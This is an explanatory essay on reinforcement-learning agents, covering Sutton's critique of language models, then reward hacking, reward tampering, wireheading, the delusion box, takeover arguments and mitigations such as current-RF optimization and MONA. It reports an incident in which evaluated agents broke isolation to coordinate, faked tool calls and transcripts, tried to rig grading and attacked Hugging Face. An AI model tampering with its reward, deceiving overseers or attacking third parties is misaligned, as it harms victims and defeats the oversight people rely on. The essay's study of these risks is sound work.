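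Sutton's best evidence that reinforcement learning can work is animals. He told Patel that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he considers language a thin layer on top. Nobody gives a squirrel, or a baby, examples of the right muscle movements. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already provided much of the ability, and Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute. He says that the industry is making ghosts, imperfect replicas of what people have written, instead of animals.

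The comparison has a weakness, which Patel pointed out to Karpathy. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore passes on something closer to a learning algorithm than a store of knowledge, and a better learning algorithm is what Sutton is looking for. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pre-training gives a model both knowledge and the ability to solve problems, and that the knowledge may be holding agents back by making them poor at anything the internet doesn't cover.

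Sutton has another reason not to worry about the effort of starting from nothing. Every child has to learn about the world again, but people can copy agents, so only the first agent would have to start from nothing. He expects copying to save much more effort than learning from people would. Copies would also start with abilities, so they would avoid the problem of rare rewards, though the first agent would still face it.

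### Where human knowledge runs out

Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that even a perfect imitator of humans would reach a limit. They say developers have used up most of the high-quality data in mathematics, programming and science, or soon will. They expect agents to generate better data themselves through long streams of experience instead of short conversations. These agents would operate computers and laboratory equipment directly and be rewarded for measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a material. Users would help choose which results count. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

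Silver and Sutton illustrate the limits of learning from human reasoning by imagining an agent trained on the reasoning of earlier times. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in things. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to God, 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics and 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People moved past each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without such contact with reality, they write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

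The example is persuasive about beliefs, but human text also contains observations. By 1900, astronomers had published measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain but relativity later did. Patel, summarizing Sutton's case, says that a language model trained on the data of 1900 couldn't have come up with relativity. That is probably true of a model that only imitates, since it would repeat the explanations of the time. A model also rewarded for theories that fit the published measurements might do better, but it would still reach a limit when it needed an experiment that nobody had run.

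Javed makes the same objection to synthetic (artificially generated) training data as to hand-built simulators. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he asked who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would first have to work out what good training data looks like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them. Patel's summary includes the same complaint about RL on language models, describing their training problems as "human furnished playgrounds". Mathematics is least affected, because a proof checker can check a model's proofs for any problem it sets itself.

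Mathematics is also where the record of 2026 is strongest. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors in the problems in between and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but no plausible correction could explain most of the gain.

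FrontierMath can't show that a model has passed the limits of human knowledge, because its problems have answers that their authors already know. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) are more relevant. They were written by a model the company hasn't released, and many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Outside mathematicians have had little time to check the manuscripts. Even a valid Lean proof doesn't establish that a theorem is new or important, or that its formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

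If a substantial share of the manuscripts holds up, a system that presumably began with human text, as OpenAI's released models did, has added to human mathematics. That would refute the idea that human data permanently limits any system that starts from it. It would be consistent with what Silver and Sutton wrote, because they predicted that RL would take mathematics beyond existing human data. But their prediction seems to be coming true inside the language-model companies, which is a problem for the RL-first companies.

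Sutton's 2026 account of discovery helps to explain why. According to The Decoder, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Pure generative AI produces variations but doesn't evaluate them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". A proof checker provides the evaluation in mathematics, and running the code often provides it in programming. In medicine, a language model could propose a thousand drugs, but evaluating them would take laboratories and patients. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence of how well this method will work in the empirical sciences, where the animism example applies.

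### What can a frozen model still learn?

Sutton says a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients, which nobody could have taught them in advance. This is an example of his big world hypothesis. He thinks the dream behind language models is to teach an agent everything beforehand so that it never has to learn on the job. Patel agrees that the inability to learn on the job is a real gap. He adds that a language model uses most of its computing power serving users after release and learns nothing from doing so.

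Like Silver and Sutton, Karpathy counts adaptation within a conversation as learning, and he also counts the notes about a project that programming agents keep in text files. He would therefore not say that language models learn nothing after training.

Patel's interview with Karpathy includes a calculation that shows both the appeal and the limits of learning in context. It uses Meta's Llama 3 model, whose 70-billion-weight version trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the weights store

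(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

When the same model reads a token in a conversation, it adds about 320 kilobytes to its working record of the text, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights retain from each token of training text. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something a person read a year ago and the context to working memory. This helps explain why a model with frozen weights can seem to learn so quickly within a conversation. But the record of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights, and it disappears when the conversation ends unless it is saved. Newer models compress the record, but they still can't keep years of experience this way. They have to write short notes instead, which may leave out something that matters later.

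The best test of adaptation in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the games were released in March, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so its score can be compared directly with those of other models. With a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

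These scores are strong evidence against two claims Sutton made in 2025. He told Patel that a language model doesn't really predict what will happen next and won't change its behavior when something unexpected happens. It's hard to see how a model that ignored surprises could learn the rules of unfamiliar games. He also said that "there's nothing in them" to make language models generalize well, and that when they do, it's because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. He can still say that about Astra, since outsiders don't know how many similar games it was trained on. But a frozen model can adapt, if adapting means working out a new situation within one session.

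The premise survives in a narrower form. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from one model replacing another, after OpenAI and its rivals had done more training. No model improved by playing between March and September. Engineers also produced the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, by finding a better way to manage what the model keeps in its context. In Sutton's terms, all of this progress happened at design time. Astra's weights are unchanged when a session ends, so unless it has saved notes, it will have to discover the same game again. It lacks retention, the last step in Sutton's account of discovery.

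Patel suggests that developers could let a model call a training procedure as a tool, so that it decides what to learn permanently. Researchers he knows have told him that the simplest version, training the model on everything it observes, doesn't work well. He takes no position on whether more refined versions would work. Sutton and Javed expect those versions to have the forgetting problem described earlier.

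Carmack's proposed benchmark, which runs through the same eight Atari games three times, could show how much this matters. If a language model looked at every fourth frame of a game's 400,000 and used 100 tokens per image, one pass through that game would take ten million tokens, or about 3.2 terabytes of working record at Llama 3's rate. The model would therefore have to rely on notes, and notes about strategy may not help much with timing a jump. If a frozen model still kept improving from round to round, the case for changing the weights would be much weaker.

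## Whether reward-maximizing agents would tamper with their reward

If the RL-first programs succeed and agents that learn from reward throughout their lives overtake language models, the reward signal would be the designers' main way of telling an agent what to do. An agent can collect reward without doing what its designer wanted, as the textbook's chess program does when it takes pieces but loses the game. A more capable agent might interfere with the reward signal itself.

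### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Suppose the can-collecting robot drops its cans into a bin, where a lever sends a reward of +1 each time something pushes it down. If the robot takes cans out of the bin and drops them in again, that is reward hacking, because the lever works as built but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. In a well-known case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the boat scored points by spinning in circles while on fire and never followed the race course. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of RL agents, recounts the case in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

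If the robot presses the lever with its gripper, it is tampering with its reward, because it interferes with the process that produces the reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simple case in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants to give a reward of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but these values are stored on tiles of the grid, and the agent flips a value's sign by standing on its tile. An agent that flips the value for rocks is then rewarded for gathering them.

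The line between the two isn't always sharp, and researchers use the words differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for example, uses "reward hacking" for both. It also lists the parts of the process that an agent might interfere with: the human feedback, the observations that the reward depends on, the code that computes the reward, and the memory location that holds the result.

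Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its reward signal, for instance by writing the largest possible number into the memory that holds it. The name refers to wires in the brain. In a 1954 experiment cited in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would keep pressing a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains.

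In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. If every can in the robot's first building was red, the robot may go after fire extinguishers in the second. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would register the drug as good. Some people go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. This is admirable in a person, but an AI agent that acted this way would be overruling the reward function its designer wrote.

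### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal reward-maximizer would do if it could control its own inputs. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical idealization that no real computer could run. It considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They placed a "delusion box" between this agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent gives it and can rewrite whatever the agent observes, including the reward.

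Rewards run from 0 to 1, so an agent with a working box can have 1 at every step. At first the agent doesn't know whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box is there. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ring and Orseau tilt the comparison toward honesty by assuming that without a box honest work might pay the full 1, so it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore turns to the box, at the latest, when

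P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work gives 0.9, it does so by the time it is 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but only the maximum reward prevents it.

Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, except that their agent can replace the reward and leave the rest of what it observes untouched, so it can still reason and follow events. They then let the world rewrite the agent's program. The agent can now lose its reward only by losing its own code, and they argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one built only to survive. A robot of this kind would guard its charging dock instead of collecting cans.

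Their argument for the survival result covers a simplified case, in which the agent already knows its environment and its program can change into only one trivial alternative. They also found that an agent that seeks knowledge, unlike one that seeks reward, has no lasting use for the box, because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing.

### When tampering pays

A real agent would have to work to gain access to its reward signal before it could tamper with it. Suppose the intended task gives a reward of 1 per step, while tampering takes 50 steps with no reward and then gives 10 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, the intended task is worth 1/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ⁵⁰ × 10/(1 − γ).

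| Discount rate | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.955 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 605 |
| None (average reward per step) | 1 | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has no reason to tamper with its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent look further ahead but leaves its goal otherwise unchanged, tampering is worth six times as much as honest work.

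How far ahead a discounted agent looks depends on the length of a step. Keen's Atari agent discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per image and sees 30 images per second, so 50 steps take less than two seconds. A tampering plan that took an hour would need 108,000 steps, and the discount would reduce its value to almost nothing. But under the Alberta Plan's average-reward objective, a delay of 50 steps without reward doesn't count against a plan, and neither would a delay of 50 million, so the objective removes the main reason for an agent to reject a slow tampering plan.

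Two things weaken the incentive to tamper. First, the plan may fail. If people would then switch the agent off for good, tampering at a discount factor of 0.99 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 17%. Second, designers can cap the reward, which leaves an agent that already earns close to the cap with much less to gain. If the most it can get per step is 1 and honest work already earns 0.9, tampering at the same discount factor is worth about 60, against 90 for honest work. An agent that maximizes average reward would still gain from successful tampering, getting 1 per step instead of 0.9, but a risk of failure above 10% would be enough to deter it.

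### Would an advanced agent see the opportunity?

These sums matter only if the agent can predict the payoff. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced one would. They consider an agent that plans in an unfamiliar environment and has to learn from its reward what its goal is. Keen's robot, which reads its reward from a printed pattern beside the game, makes a good example. Two hypotheses fit everything it has ever observed:

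- Reward comes from scoring points in the game.
- Reward comes from the +1 pattern reaching the camera.

In normal play the two never come apart, which Cohen and colleagues call a "fundamental ambiguity" in the data. An agent with a free arm could test them by holding a card with the +1 pattern in front of the camera. The reward would arrive, and no later observation could refute the second hypothesis. (The pattern that marks each new reward would have to change too, so the agent would need a pair of cards to keep the rewards coming.)

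Their conclusion requires the agent to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. A planner does this by design, since OaK's models predict reward, as would the world model Silver and Sutton want. It is harder to grant that the model would also represent the machinery behind the reward, because by Sutton's own big world hypothesis an agent's model leaves out almost everything. A robot would learn about a pattern it sees 30 times a second long before it learned about its own memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) grants that an agent would need to understand computing and machine learning at a high level to tamper successfully with the computer that stores its rewards. It adds that an agent with no chance to tamper during training may still work out the possibility later, and reinterpret all its past rewards as the product of that mechanism.

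The agent must also have no strong initial bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge has no such bias, but one first trained on human text might, because people who write about games treat the score as important and the camera as incidental.

Testing the hypotheses has to take little time and carry little risk, and tests vary a lot in both. Holding up a card takes seconds, while breaking into a guarded computer might take months and end with the agent switched off. The agent's owners can make testing slower or riskier.

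To tamper with its reward, an agent needs actions varied enough to reach the reward process. Keen's agent doesn't meet this condition because none of its 18 joystick moves affects the camera. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a short summary of the argument, accepts that an AI with restricted actions doesn't meet the condition either, but notes that internet access would make many more actions available. The agents Silver and Sutton hope to build would meet it because they would operate computers directly.

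Finally, the agent has to be able to beat the people who would stop it. Towards AI compares this to playing Go against AlphaGo. The comparison overstates the agent's chances, because a game of Go starts even. People would start with control of the building, the electricity and the hardware, and probably with other AI systems on their side. But that advantage shrinks as they give the agent more freedom, and useful agents need a lot of freedom.

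In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter drew a much stronger conclusion, that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This conclusion requires the agent to keep taking resources to protect its reward after seizing it, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. An average-reward agent has much more reason to do so than one that discounts heavily, because threats beyond the discounting agent's horizon barely reduce its expected discounted reward.

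### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Predictions of reward tampering assume that an agent trained on reward tries to get reward. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on RL theory, disputes this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" because it strengthens the computations that led up to it. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, the computations active in its network concern trash and cans, so training strengthens the habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to learn "do whatever leads to reward" than to expect it to learn "do whatever leads to blue walls" because the room happened to be blue.

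The mathematics of the simplest RL methods supports him. These methods, called policy gradients, change the weights after each action by

α × (return that followed) × ∇log π(action taken)

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action. An action the agent has never taken never enters this formula. A robot that has never touched its bin's lever gets no push toward touching it, however much reward the lever would bring.

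Turner adds that an agent that had come to care about picking up trash would have a reason to leave the lever alone. It could foresee that pressing the lever would train it to keep pressing and leave the trash on the floor. He thinks this is roughly why most people don't wirehead. He considers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward, and answers that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things.

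In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradients that use no world model, such as the PPO algorithm that trained the simulated ant. He had already accepted that AIXI would wirehead, though he doubts that any real trained system resembles it. He expects the main lessons to carry over to agents with models, but expects those agents' values to differ depending on the setup. The writer Gwern disagrees. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, he holds that a broad range of RL algorithms do make reward their target.

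OaK is the kind of agent for which the answer matters most, and Turner's defense looks weak there. Suppose the robot has learned from its work that reward follows whenever the bin's lever goes down, and has learned from opening doors that its gripper can push levers. It has never pushed this one. A world model that generalizes well can combine the two facts. Suppose the robot is ten steps from the bin and could press the lever 100 times. The trip to the dock scored 8 in OaK's planning, and the same sum for the lever gives

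100 − (110 × 0.1) + 0 = 89

The robot presses the lever the first time its model connects doing so with reward, even though it has never been rewarded for pressing it. OaK's way of forming skills makes this more likely, because "lever down" predicts reward better than anything else in the building and would therefore rank high among the features that the robot practices reaching.

Turner could reply that people also plan, yet they can foresee the pleasure of a drug and refuse it. The learned values they use to judge a plan may differ from the reward it would bring. An artificial planner could do the same if it relied mainly on learned values. But OaK's models predict reward directly and add it to a plan's score, so correctly predicting the reward from tampering makes tampering score higher. Nobody has built a finished OaK agent, so whether one would balance predicted reward and learned values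 as people do is an open question.

Learning at run time also weakens Turner's case for simpler agents. He recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. Suppose a robot presses the button by accident once in a billion steps while exploring. At 30 steps per second, one robot would press it about once a year. A thousand robots that pooled their learning would press it about every nine hours, and each accident would make the next more likely. A frozen network could have the same accident but would not learn from it.

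### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, that number might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the combination. This creates two levels of optimization, with user feedback on top and measured signals below, so a little human feedback could steer a large amount of learning. They argue that if an agent set out to fill the world with paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it got far, but they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

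Byrnes agrees with them that future AI will probably be built on this kind of RL, but thinks the safety plan would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results over five years could steal money to hire tutors, or threaten the examiner. If the user's satisfaction also counts toward the reward, the agent can increase its reward by forcing the user to express satisfaction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that agents could have this incentive to coerce anyone whose judgment is part of the reward.

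A small calculation shows why the upper level may not help. Suppose the reward is half the day's steps divided by 10,000, plus half the hours of sleep divided by 8. A user who walks 10,000 steps and sleeps 8 hours gives the agent a reward of 1. Putting the tracker on a paint shaker until it registers 100,000 steps raises the reward to 5.5. The user complains, and the system bases the reward entirely on sleep. Sedating the user for 16 hours now gives the agent a reward of 2. The correction worked as designed but moved the agent from one bad strategy to another. Byrnes compares the set of possible combinations to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions.

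Byrnes argues from examples and hasn't proved that every reward of the kind Silver and Sutton propose is dangerous. He invites them to write down a reward function that he can't find a way to game. Byrnes grants that their proposal would probably work for agents that can't hide what they are doing, since people can notice the cheating. He calls this the "usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and train again. He worries that the loop ends once an agent can plan around it, because the agent would then treat a developer who might change its reward as an obstacle.

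User feedback can also go wrong when the agent doesn't cheat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewards often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. A user who thinks going to the gym will get them fit may be most satisfied on days they go. A reward fitted to that satisfaction favors gym visits, and an agent that maximizes it may keep sending an injured user back.

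### Taking away the incentive

Some researchers have tried to design agents that gain nothing from tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose current-RF optimization, in which the agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now. Suppose the agent on the grid has time to gather three diamonds and five rocks. A standard agent expects a reward of 3 if it gathers only the diamonds, and 8 if it first changes the reward for each rock from −1 to 1 and then gathers everything, so it makes the change. A current-RF agent still counts each rock as −1, so it values the second plan at 3 − 5 = −2 and leaves the tile alone.

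This principle protects the reward function but not its inputs, so an agent could leave the function intact and still manipulate the data fed into it. The principle may also give the agent a reason to stop people from changing the function, which is a serious drawback if they need to correct it. Finally, the agent must have access to the function to evaluate its plans, whereas the Alberta Plan's agent receives only a number as its reward.

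Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions address tampering with the inputs to the reward. The agent scores the state of the world as its model represents it, instead of scoring the signals it receives. Pressing the lever gains nothing, because the model still shows the same number of cans in the bin. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that the agent needs an accurate model, and an agent with a bad one has worse problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem for OaK is that its designers must find where the agent represents "can in the bin". They would have no fixed place to look, because OaK invents and discards its own concepts.

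Myopic training shortens the agent's horizon instead. At a discount rate of 0, the tampering plan in the table is worth 0 and honest work is worth 1. Byrnes discusses Google DeepMind's version, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The agent gets reward only for the immediate result of each step, plus an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks useful in the long run. A robot on its way to the lever would get no credit for the later reward, and an overseer who understood where it was going wouldn't approve.

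An agent trained with MONA can't follow a long plan whose point the overseer fails to see. Silver and Sutton consider such plans the main attraction of learning from experience, and for this reason they reject rewards based on humans judging actions in advance. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting and that general AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia and other remedies, including imitating people and making the agent averse to risk, and have concerns about all of them. So far, the easiest remedies to apply take away much of what the RL-first companies are trying to build.

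### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The best evidence on tampering by capable systems comes from language models that developers trained further with RL. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI gave access to messages and transcripts to two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and to a researcher from Redwood Research.

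Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to generate any flag they needed. They didn't just submit the flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Instead, they tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their transcripts, and tamper with the grading. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check that the agents were trying to fool.

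Trying to rig the grading is reward tampering if the grade counts as the reward. But this was an evaluation, so the grades presumably weren't going to change the agents' weights. The agents sought a passing grade even though it would bring no reward, which fits Turner's account better than Cohen's. Training seems to have given them a goal that usually went along with reward.

Some agents also ruined their own runs to get information for the others, which an agent that maximized its own score would not do. The recruiters' choice of agents weakens this evidence, because they sought out those with little left to lose, including some that had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. METR quotes one agent that decided not to join after reasoning that the activity was malicious. Most of the others recognized that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway.

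The investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not examine how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had called in July for investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular RL runs. Without such an investigation, simpler explanations remain possible. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. The harm to the victim is the same either way, and Byrnes similarly said of RL agents in general that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent is explicitly thinking about reward.

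### How much of the risk belongs to the RL-first route?

The Hugging Face attack shows that tampering isn't limited to agents that learn from scratch, since language models with enough RL already attempt it. But three features of the RL-first designs would make it worse. First, unlike a chatbot, an agent that learns for life would still have a reward signal to seize after its developer released it. Second, it would plan with models that predict reward, over a horizon that may have no end. Third, any trick it stumbled on would change its weights.

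Byrnes adds a fourth difference in *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects these failures to "come roaring back" in the next generation of AI because designers write RL reward functions in code. Developers can tell a language model in plain words that passing the tests by deleting them doesn't count, but they can't explain this to an agent without language, which receives only a numerical reward.

RL-first agents would also be safer in one respect, at least for some years, because they would start out knowing less. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew how package servers and authentication codes work, and they had read the paper that described the scorer. An agent that learned only from its own experience would first have to discover that it runs on a computer. It could learn to press a lever long before it could attack a data center. Researchers would have time to study tampering in agents too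 weak to do much harm, but designers could also see years of good behavior and learn little from it about what a more capable version would do.

Keen's robot would allow an inexpensive first test. Researchers could add a motor that slides a card over the spot where the camera reads the reward, and let the agent learn to move the card while it is blank. Then they could print the +1 pattern on the card, where the agent can see it. An agent trained by policy gradients alone should discover only by accident that covering the spot with the card earns reward. If an agent that plans with a learned model used the card as soon as it saw the pattern, the experiment would show that an agent can tamper through foresight alone.

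## Goals the agent sets for itself

Even an agent that does not tamper with its reward signal can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Suppose the can-collecting robot keeps driving to its dock with a nearly full battery. It may have set itself the subgoal of reaching the dock in order to learn a skill. It may be earning an intrinsic reward there, which it generates itself in addition to the reward for cans. Or it may have predicted that a full battery will let it collect more cans later, which makes charging an instrumental goal.

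One trip to the dock would look the same in each case, but the cases would differ if the designer stopped rewarding the robot for collecting cans. The instrumental goal would disappear along with the plan it served. An agent built to the OaK design would eventually delete the subgoal as useless. The intrinsic reward would keep the robot going to the dock.

### Skills the agent learns but doesn't use

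OaK's subgoals come from its five-stage loop. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to pose them. The agent estimates the value V(s) of a state as a weighted sum of its features. To turn a feature into a subtask, it replaces the feature's current weight w with w̄, one of the highest values that weight has had. If a skill ends in state s, the agent scores the ending as

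z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

where x(s) is the strength of the feature in that state. The second term is the "stopping bonus". The skill also collects ordinary reward along the way, so the subtask is "reward-respecting".

Suppose driving to the dock reduces the robot's reward by 3 and leaves it in a state worth 10, while staying put is worth 11. The feature "on the dock" currently contributes 2 of the 10, but it contributed 7 when the battery was low, so the bonus is the difference, 5.

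Learning the skill: −3 + 10 + 5 = 12, which beats 11

Planning on true reward: −3 + 10 = 7, which doesn't

The robot therefore learns how to reach the dock but doesn't go there. If the battery runs down and the weight rises back to 7, the dock is worth 15 and the trip scores 12 without any bonus. The robot then goes there, using the skill it has already learned.

Sutton and Machado's group tested the method on a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, with a penalty of 1 for each step through a field on the direct route. The reward-respecting skill went around the field, and planning with it was much faster than planning one step at a time. A skill trained only to find the shortest path to the doorway cut through the field, and planning with it was slower than planning with no skills at all. When the researchers raised the bonus weight from 1 to 100, the reward-respecting skill cut through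 the field too. The planner still eventually found the best route because it did not count the bonus.

This is a good safeguard, but such skills could still act as drives, for example during practice. The grid agent learned its skill from random wandering, but a robot moving its wheels at random would rarely reach a dock, so it would have to practice on purpose. Each practice trip in the example gives up 4 units of reward. The bonus also matters if the agent keeps following a skill after the reason for it has gone, or if its model of the skill is wrong. And because OaK's planner works in the background, a policy trained on the bonus could act before the planner had checked it, if that policy gained control of the wheels.

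Researchers call agents that generate their own goals and learning signals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). OaK fits the definition, although its planner still plans for the designer's reward. Other autotelic agents have no higher objective than the goals they choose. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes how they pick goals to suit their current abilities and reward themselves for reaching them.

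*A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) cites experiments in which such agents explored efficiently and built their own curriculum by choosing tasks they were getting better at. A robot that worked this way would practice opening drawers if its success rate there had just risen from 20% to 35%, and spend less time on docking if that rate had only risen from 90% to 91%. This is a sensible way to acquire skills, but it takes no account of what people want. Autotelic agents generally choose new goals from those they have already achieved, according to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023). If the robot once wedged a fire door shut by accident, "door wedged shut" could become a goal. People can steer a "teachable" agent away from such goals with instructions, demonstrations or feedback, if they notice in time.

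### Curiosity and the noisy TV

An intrinsic reward differs from the stopping bonus because the planner counts it. The best-known kind is curiosity, which rewards the agent for errors in its own predictions:

bonus = size of the difference between what the agent predicted and what it observed

The bonus draws the agent toward things it doesn't yet understand and should fade as it learns them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone, without any game score. They learned to play many Atari games, and one got past more than 11 levels of Super Mario. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep a rally going. According to the study, game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty often resembles playing well.

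The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes reached the maze's goal consistently. This "noisy TV" problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction-error rewards in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 5 the first time it opens an unfamiliar door and almost nothing by the twentieth. If a screen of random static gives a bonus of 2 every time, then over a long life the robot gets the largest total bonus by watching static.

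An obvious fix is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error, since predictions of random noise don't improve with practice. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method of this kind. But real improvement is hard to tell from luck. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test on a grid where some cells were pure noise. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for each one-step drop in its error had a mean error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

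*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which treats TV-watching as reward hacking, suggests rewarding only changes in the prediction error Φ:

bonus = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

If γ = 0.99 and the error is 0 in the corridor and 2 at the television, the robot gets 1.98 for turning to the screen, −0.02 for each further step of watching, and −2 for turning away. Discounted over the whole visit, these rewards add up to zero. The bonus can still guide exploration, but the agent can't build up reward by collecting it repeatedly.

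Without such a repair, curiosity could be a worse problem in an office than in a maze, because the robot will never exactly predict the people in the office. It might get more reward from setting off a fire alarm than from exploring an empty corridor.

### Empowerment as a reward for control

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards an agent for being in a position to control what happens next. As *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it, the empowerment of a state s is

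E(s) = max I(A ; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. As before, I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The quantity comes from communication theory, where the channel capacity of a noisy telephone line is the most information it can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message, and the future is what arrives at the other end.

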